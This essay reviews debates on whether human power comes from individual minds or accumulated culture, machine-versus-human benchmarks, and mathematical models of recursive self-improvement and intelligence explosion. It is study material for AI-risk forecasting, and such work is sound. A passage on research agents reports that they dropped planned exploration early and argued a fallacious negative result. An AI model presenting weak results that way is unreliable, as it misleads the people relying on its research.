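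How much understanding matters probably depends on how fast conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2021) argues that a person who copies a technique blindly will often be stuck when the materials run out or the task changes, while someone who knows why it works can adapt it. Recent techne also relies much more on theory than kayaks did. Physicists had to understand fission before they could build a nuclear reactor, for example. The sceptical case built on foragers and rolling wheels is therefore weaker for the kinds of techne that could threaten civilisation.

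### Small populations and lost tools

If populations hold knowledge that no individual could recreate, small or isolated populations should sometimes lose it. This seems to have happened to the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, though they remembered that such things had existed. In about 1862 migrants from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make these tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and the population grew.

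The more famous case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, and its inhabitants apparently lost bone tools and warm clothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this in 2004 with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners fall short, but a lucky or inventive one may do better than the teacher. The average change in skill per generation is

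Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is the loss in a typical attempt at copying, and β measures how widely the results scatter. Suppose that α is five times β. Skill then declines in any population of fewer than about 83 people, because too few of them try for anyone to match the teacher. With 20 learners the average falls by 1.4β per generation, while with 100 it rises by 0.2β. A harder skill needs more people, and raising α from five to six times β raises the threshold to about 227.

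Vaesen, Collard, Cosgrove and Roebroeks argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model's link between population and skill disappears if people learn only from their parents or simply copy the majority, and that it is absent from the records of many foraging societies. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that even a small tendency to copy successful people restores the link. They added that what matters is how many people share information, including neighbours from other groups, rather than the census population. This second reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test because archaeologists can rarely measure who talked to whom.

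The reply left the Tasmanian case to another paper. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them, and this is hard to rule out from the archaeological record. The Polar Inuit are stronger evidence because they started using their lost tools again as soon as someone could teach them how.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and three colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then had 15 attempts and could study another group member's design after each one. Tools were less likely to deteriorate in larger groups, which were also more likely to still be making both kinds at the end.

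Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Such disagreements arise easily because a group of sixteen has sixteen chances to preserve a good net, so it may succeed even if its average member learns no more than someone in a smaller group. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, count five experiments by four research groups in favour of an effect of group size, but also report exceptions. In one, people who had to study several earlier makers of paper aeroplanes did no better than their predecessors, while people who studied only one improved. Together, the experiments make an effect of group size plausible where people can choose whom to copy, but no one knows how large that effect is outside the laboratory.

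### Two readings of the gap between apes and humans

Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that fairly modest changes to the brain turned earlier hominids into humans and vastly increased their power over the world. He also argues that natural selection did not need to become stronger to produce each further gain. If he is right, a modest improvement in a machine's design might also have enormous effects.

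The rival reading attributes the power to the collective brain, the anthropologists' term for the knowledge a population builds up as people learn from each other and from earlier generations. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares societies to brains, in that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. On this view, Franklin's officers had brains as good as those of the Netsilik but lacked the centuries of discoveries that the Netsilik had inherited.

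These readings are partly compatible. Chimpanzees raised in human homes absorbed very little of the culture around them. Viki, whom two psychologists raised like a child in the 1940s, learned to say about four words. Something in the human brain had to change before culture could accumulate, as Herrmann and colleagues also believe. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that a small change in brains made the difference, while the anthropologists are right that most of humanity's power came later, from accumulated culture.

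They disagree about whether further improvements of the same kind would have further effects of the same size. If the human brain crossed a threshold by becoming able to accumulate culture, that gain was available only once. Humans then had modern-sized brains for about 290,000 years before anyone farmed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superior brains bring great power quickly. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that this is a short time for evolution, and that minds better than ours might have needed far less time.

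The history of one species can't settle where techne comes from. Our ancestors' brains, language, hands, childhoods and group sizes all changed over the same few million years, and nobody can rerun the process with one of them held fixed. The Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second trial. They had brains as large as ours but lived in smaller, more scattered groups, and they disappeared after modern humans reached their territory. Their disappearance fits the collective-brain reading, but climate, disease and interbreeding could also explain it. Our species is also a biased sample, because only a species with a great deal of techne would ask where techne comes from.

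### Machines as a collective brain

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the social reading to machines. They argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion", including primate groups, language, and the institutions that grew up around writing, created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual minds. They consider the Sumerian system of grain accounting more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts, because he had no idea of their role in the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). They call the idea of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

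The paper is an argument and contains no new data. Its first example, that primate intelligence grew with group size, doesn't quite fit, and language and writing are much better examples. The evidence from primates is largely a correlation between group size and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, so individual brains were improving too. Even that correlation is open to doubt. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than sociality did.

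Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" for a change in how minds are organised, whatever its speed, so they can say it is "already here". The fear that AI will make years of progress in months is a different concern, and a society of machines might make such rapid progress just as a single machine could. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and then combine the results. A million copies of one program that share what they learn would be a collective brain, with or without people in it.

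Such a population would have some advantages over a human one. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three things that drive innovation: how well people are connected, how faithfully they pass knowledge on, and how much their ideas differ. Machines can exchange messages at any distance and copy files without error. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that α is zero, so skill rises in a population of any size, and even a small group of machines would not lose skills as the Tasmanians did. A human generation takes decades, but programs could pass on an improvement within hours. The social reading is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff. In *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, berglund (2020) similarly argues that humans leapt ahead because culture replaced biological evolution as the means of improvement, and that AI would need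 a comparable change of mechanism to do the same. The essay's candidates include rapid coordination between AI systems and recursive self-improvement.

In the model, having a thousand times as many learners adds only 6.9β to the gain per generation, and only if they learn independently. A million copies with the same habits and blind spots will tend to make the same mistakes, so they may add no more to the gain than a few dozen different minds would. Constant contact can make this worse. Derex and Mesoudi report models in which groups that mix too often become alike and have fewer distinct ideas to combine.

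Evans and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They write that, in an earlier study, two AI models trained to reason step by step (DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) spontaneously produced internal debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates improved their accuracy on hard problems. A single model can apparently generate some diversity of its own, but internal debate cannot add facts the model never learned. Evidence from whole populations of agents is much weaker. Evans and colleagues offer Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of the future, but *Autoreflection* (2026) calls it a "uniquely messy corpus" in which some of the supposed agents could be humans.

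Human populations also learned by trying things out, as an Inuit hunter did when he shot at caribou with a new bow. Machines that share what they learn would still have to wait for the result of a physical trial like that.

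## Tests of machines against people

Some tests put people and machines on the same scale, so researchers can see when machines reached the level of a human beginner and when they passed the best human. In board games, getting from one to the other took decades. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, AI models' scores rose from almost zero to above the typical human player's in less than six months in 2026. But in a study published that August, AI agents failed to answer two open research questions, even though they had computers, money and tools.

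### From beginner to champion

Yudkowsky has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence. If he is right, a machine that reaches the level of a weak human should pass the strongest very soon afterwards. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, disputes this. The project's researchers measured how long programs took to get from the level of human beginners to that of the best humans on several tasks. They looked for data on how well each group performed and for the year in which a program first reached each level.

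| Task | Program at beginner level | Program above the best human level found | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are rougher than the table suggests. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956, though it is unclear how well it played. It ends with a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion Marion Tinsley. Tinsley, who had cancer, withdrew after six draws, so the match didn't show which of them was stronger. AI Impacts warns that its information came mostly from Wikipedia, whose articles contradicted each other.

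Chess has better records because players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating is 2,882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a 1957 program at about 800. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902. It doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

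*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to cross that range, but it had only informed guesses about the early programs, which seldom entered human tournaments. MIRI points out that programs passed from the weakest professionals to the strongest within a year. Both are right, because most of the human range in Go lies below the professionals. Anyone who started paying attention only when programs could challenge a professional had about a year's notice.

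In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at the category of each photograph. Five people took it without training for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median score was 81%, an error rate of 19%. A person who had studied the categories had an error rate of 5.1%. The best program of 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, and one from 2015 had a rate of 4.5%.

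Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* looks at programs that detect an eye disease from photographs. The average specialist caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5% on the same measures, and Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. The 1996 program was already close to expert level, so this example covers only the top of the human range. Johnson puts the time to cross the range at about ten years, although these two programs are twenty years apart.

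One reason the times differ so much is that the human range is much wider in some tasks than in others. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the 2,082 points between a beginner and the best chess player ever mean odds of roughly 160,000 to one. On ImageNet, an untrained person makes less than four times as many mistakes as a trained one. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a wider range in chess makes sense because people have studied the game for centuries and the best players train from childhood, while nobody sorts ImageNet photographs for a living. AI Impacts suspects that chess programs helped raise the highest human rating, because top players learn from them. Much of the human range in chess therefore comes from books, teachers and computers, as Jebari and Lundborg would expect.

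Another reason is that these are the times people needed to invent a method and build fast enough computers, not the times a machine needed to learn. Once DeepMind had the right method for Go, AlphaGo Zero passed every human in three days. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* uses the four decades of computer chess as evidence that machines cross the human range slowly. Those decades are good evidence that no law of nature makes the crossing fast, but the next crossing may not take as long, because it starts with today's methods and chips. AI Impacts accepts that recursive self-improvement might make the crossing much faster.

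Good data are also scarce. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project, set out to collect more crossing times but largely turned to other questions, partly because researchers compare some programs only with experts. Without results for beginners and average people, nobody can say when a program entered the human range.

### Test scores and output

People's IQ scores look fairly similar only because psychologists fit them to a bell curve. Their output is distributed very differently. In 2012 O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law, in which a few people achieve far more than everyone else and most people are below the average. The distribution is clearly not a bell curve, though other researchers doubt that it is exactly a power law.

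Programmers are the best-known case. A 1967 study gave rise to the claim that the best are 28 times as fast as the worst, but *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) calls that figure incorrect. In newer data reported in Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), the fastest person to write a given program in Java took 3.8 hours and the slowest took 63, a ratio of about 17. Comparing extremes exaggerates the spread, though, and the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles is only 2.55. If machines doubled their ability every six months, as in the earlier example, they would cross a range of 17 in about two years and a range of 2.55 in about eight months. The length of the transition therefore depends heavily on how many outliers one includes.

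Neither IQ tests nor measures of output capture techne well. People take IQ tests with almost none of their tools. Output is a better measure, because scientists and programmers produce it with the help of computers, libraries and colleagues. But the Java programmers all solved the same problem on ordinary computers, so differences in their times mostly don't reflect differences in equipment. Counts of scientific papers do reflect access to laboratories and money, but they also reflect luck and reputation, and a paper need not solve any problem.

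Large differences in output can also come from small differences between people. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. He suggested that a scientist needs several abilities at once, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight abilities would then produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). If Shockley was right, a wide spread in techne does not show that techne has little to do with the mind.

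AI Impacts doubts that we can learn much about the pace of AI from human variation. Some of the variation probably comes from harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a part will make it better. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives a similar explanation and adds that going far beyond the human peak often takes a lot of resources.

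### ARC-AGI and the missing memory

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designs tests that people can pass but current machines can't. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while models at the time scored in the low single digits. By February 2026, Google was reporting a score of 84.6% for a version of its Gemini 3 model.

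ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that come without instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal, then plan their moves. About 500 members of the public took the tests that set the human baseline, and people can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

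The two set-ups differ in what Astra can remember. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra chooses which notes to keep, and only those notes carry over as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Software condenses long conversations as well, so that Astra can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both versions with different amounts of reasoning:

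| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without the adapter at the highest. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology site TNW, calculates the difference as 34 points. The article also corrects a comparison that TNW itself had published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%, and news reports compared this figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had taken the test in the Standard set-up, where Astra scores 62.7%.

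The Standard set-up is better for comparing models with each other, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human players kept their memories. A model in the Standard set-up has to rely on something like written notes instead.

This case doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between intelligence and techne. Nobody would call a person's short-term memory a tool, but Astra's depends partly on software outside the model that its users can switch on or off. If that software counts as equipment, equipment raised the score by 37 points, which supports the view that a mind alone achieves much less. But the equipment did not take years to acquire. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000, than the best Standard run, at $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a similar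 jump for Sol. Equipment of this kind can make a machine much more capable very quickly, without anyone training a new model.

In a third set-up, which let Astra write and run code, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize points out that the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so this set-up can't fairly compare machine and human intelligence. It does show a machine acquiring a small amount of techne on its own.

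ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage, learning a game in fewer actions. But with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up or failed. The action count, however, starts when the game starts and doesn't include what Astra learned in training. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, taking previous experience into account, so the result doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than people in his sense.

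ARC Prize regards the result as a major step but does not claim that Astra can learn every skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a computer.

Six months is much less than the 49 years that chess took, but the two periods began at different stages of AI development. Chess programs began when computers were new. The models that failed ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 already had years of AI development behind them, and ARC Prize had chosen games that they couldn't yet play. The greater change since Deep Blue is in breadth. Chess programs could only play chess, while Astra also writes software and proves theorems. A general model can cross the range of human ability in many fields at about the same time, which makes the first premise of the argument for existential risk more plausible than any single victory over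 a champion did.

### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a very different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Each paper's authors later graded the agent's answer. The agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

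One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model have changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web. The authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1.

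The agents did the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the eleven collaborators who had made predictions, nine of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

The agents' problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist, which the author who graded the paper called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers warned both agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own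 reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues wondered whether their software had held the agents back, so they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial examples. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

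Two questions are a very small sample, and the authors who graded the papers knew a machine had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They publish the reviews, and the logs for the one question that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

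A more serious weakness is the lack of a human control. No researcher new to the question was given six days and $3,000, and such a person might also have written a paper that the authors rejected. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the graders objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, not to the number of experiments, and that the agents left time and money unused. This convincingly explains why the papers failed, but it can't show where the agents would rank among human researchers.

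The results are also hard to summarise with one number. The agents may well have been faster than most human researchers at engineering, but their judgement fell short of what the graders expected of a publishable paper. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of ranking people and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, and points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if such a scale exists. Agents that can repair a computer cluster but can't tell when an idea has failed are hard to place on that scale.

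### Experienced programmers, with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run experiments on how much faster people work with AI tools. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes the first trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

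The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports about AI and productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point the other way but are much less certain:

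| Group | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so chance could explain the apparent gains. But METR has reason to think the true gains were larger. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR therefore calls its new data unreliable as a measure of the speed-up, though its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes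 that recent models cause "material acceleration".

AI can also make work more useful without necessarily making it quicker. A researcher may use it to build an interactive data display that would never have been worth making by hand. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, it asked how much more value they created with AI as well as how much time they saved. These answers are self-reports, however, and the first trial showed how wrong those can be.

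These trials measure techne more directly than ARC-AGI-3 does, because they involve real projects with long histories, in which much of what a programmer knows is not written down. Jebari and Lundborg would have predicted the slowdown of early 2025, when models that could already solve difficult programming puzzles did not help experts in their own projects.

### A lasting gap or a short delay

Machines seem to pass closed tests before they can do the corresponding practical work. Comparing Astra's games with the rejected papers is poor evidence for this, though, because the models were different. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra, and Sol, which also failed at research, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard set-up. It is better to compare tasks within AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents outperformed human experts at tasks with a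 fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. Similar agents failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

The distinction between intelligence and techne predicts this order but doesn't explain it very well. If equipment were the obstacle, the agents should have had trouble with the chips, the software and the experiments, but they handled those best. They lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to start again, which most people would call a quality of mind. A defender of the distinction could say that research judgement is a tacit skill that young scientists pick up from older ones, and so belongs to techne. That is reasonable, but it would make the obstacle less permanent, since only one machine has to learn the skill.

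Practice probably explains more. A closed task has a score, so developers can train a model on it repeatedly, but nobody can automatically score a research idea. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually supply such a score, because the reviewers noticed so many of the real faults. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

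The delay looks short for programming. The returning programmers were slower with AI at first but probably faster within about a year, and an agent similar to the ones that failed at research had already built and released an iPhone app on its own. Open-ended research has had only one round of shadow evaluations, too few to show a trend. METR's recent finding that Anthropic's models are improving at nearly twice their former pace covers only well-defined tasks, and the index behind it may exaggerate the real gains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

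Shockley's explanation of scientific output suggests why the delay is difficult to forecast. If research output depends on the product of several abilities, one very weak ability keeps it near zero, however good the others become. Years of progress in engineering might produce no publishable papers, and a modest improvement in judgement might then produce a great many. Slow progress at open-ended work so far is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

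All of this practical work was also done on computers, where an agent can get most of the equipment it needs by typing a command. Jebari and Lundborg's argument is more plausible for laboratories, factories and governments, which neither the shadow evaluations nor METR's trials involved.

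## Mathematical models of self-improvement

When AI systems help to build their successors, progress accelerates only if their contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further. Philosophers and economists have expressed this condition in equations, which clarify what someone who expects an intelligence explosion must assume. In these models, growth can also be dangerously fast without being explosive in the mathematical sense.

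### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's simple equation for the growth of intelligence is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation relating them is close to a definition, and it yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

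In his illustration, Bostrom imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while its designers work at a constant rate. Recalcitrance must then be falling as the inverse of intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Next he lets the system work on itself. The first doubling then takes only 7.5 months. By 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. These figures follow if the system's own effort equals that of its designers at the start and then grows in proportion to its intelligence. If intelligence *I* starts at 1 and *a* is (ln 2)/18 per month, then

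d*I*/d*t* = *a* × (1 + *I*) × *I*

The factor (1 + *I*) is the combined effort of designers and machine, and the last factor comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/*I*.

That last factor does most of the work. If the starting pace and the effort stay the same and only the assumption about recalcitrance changes, the results are wildly different:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Time to grow a thousandfold |
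|---|---|
| halves | 18 months |
| stays the same | 13 years |
| doubles | more than 2,000 years |

So Bostrom needs good evidence that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad argues that the history of computing is evidence that it rises. Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity only by steadily increasing their research effort, and doubling hardware capacity does not amount to doubling intelligence.

Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance in future. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but insufficient: engineers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a machine on a larger library, or buy it more hardware. None of these obviously leads to a sustained explosion. People already have the whole Library of Congress, for example, and have made only limited gains from it. The other two reasons are a single brilliant software insight and a shift to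 general reasoning that the machine can apply to its own design. Thorstad thinks these just restate the hope of an explosion. *Superintelligence 6* similarly describes the gains from spare hardware and unread text as one-off events that have probably already happened. Bostrom's argument therefore depends mainly on a huge rise in optimisation power.

Machines that work on their own design are less speculative now than when Bostrom wrote. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI companies already report that their own models are speeding up their research. These reports are evidence of feedback, but they are not evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is low.

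### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers relies on a claim he calls the proportionality thesis: the ability to design intelligent systems always rises in proportion to intelligence itself. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that this machine designs one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. The 73rd machine is then about a thousand times as intelligent as the people who started. The length of each generation is not part of the thesis. The process would take 73 years at one generation a year, or less than a year and a half at one a week.

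The word "always" matters because, if each improvement is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the machines improve forever but never become three times as intelligent as their makers.

Chalmers expects the opposite, because he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, and he gives Turing as an example. Besides the charge of equivocation, Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. One early success can't establish a rule for dozens of generations. This objection seems right, so the proportionality thesis needs to be tested before it can give us reason to expect an explosion.

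### The standard growth model

Recent work mostly starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. Applied to AI, it becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is AI capability, *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of capability slows growth by 24% unless research effort rises.

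With a fixed staff of human researchers, growth therefore slows down forever, whatever the value of λ. But AI can supply the research effort itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R*, with the constant of proportion absorbed into *k*, gives

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

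Whether growth speeds up now depends only on the sign of λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the results are as follows:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 23% longer | 182 months | growth keeps slowing |
| −0.05 | 4% longer | 70 months | growth keeps slowing |
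| 0 | the same | 60 months | steady exponential growth |
| 0.05 | 3% shorter | 52 months | infinite at about 176 months |
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 28 months | infinite at about 32 months |

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A singularity in an equation for capability means that growth accelerates until something the equation leaves out stops it, not that capability will really become infinite.

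Over a limited range of capability, the sign of λ − β matters less than believers and sceptics tend to assume. Growth eventually explodes at a value of 0.05 and fizzles out at −0.05, but the two cases reach a thousandfold increase only 18 months apart. Even at −0.3, capability rises eightfold in the first 22 months. If the human range of techne spans a factor of about a thousand, as in the invented example earlier, machines would take two to fifteen years to cross it. Jebari and Lundborg's prolonged transition therefore requires a wide range and either a slow first doubling or a strongly negative λ − β.

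*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the same threshold in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each feedback loop and adds the results. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI software increases the amount researchers add to that efficiency each month by more than 1%. In Jones's model this elasticity is 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

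It is less clear what *A* should measure. Ord points out that in many versions it stands for efficiency rather than intelligence, so the result is an explosion of cheap labour. He considers this a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli worries that a model can instead exaggerate the feedback by letting numbers replace talent. If only the total amount of labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But many copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the crucial idea.

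### The time round the loop

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord objects that AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. He compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

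Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability can't become infinite by that date. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The doubling times in Solomonoff's speed explosion meet this condition because each is half as long as the last. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they don't produce a singularity. A singularity also requires capability to grow without bound, though the gain per cycle need not increase.

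Suppose that each trip exactly doubles capability and takes at least three months. When λ − β is 0.3, the first four doublings take 6, 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months, as before, but every later one takes three. The minimum removes the singularity. A thousandfold rise takes about 36 months instead of 28, and a millionfold rise takes 66 instead of 31.

In this example the generation time and the doubling time are the same, but in general they differ. Suppose that every trip takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays at six months, so no singularity occurs. Capability still grows a thousandfold within 24 months, sooner than in the singular case in the table. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason not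 to expect infinite capability, but it doesn't imply that progress will be slow.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Improving the software around a model might take seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and building a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of AI development and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord therefore sketches a path in which AI shortens the loop and growth accelerates, then becomes exponential at a faster but steady rate, and finally levels off. Growth might level off well below the limits of intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and training data have limits of their own.

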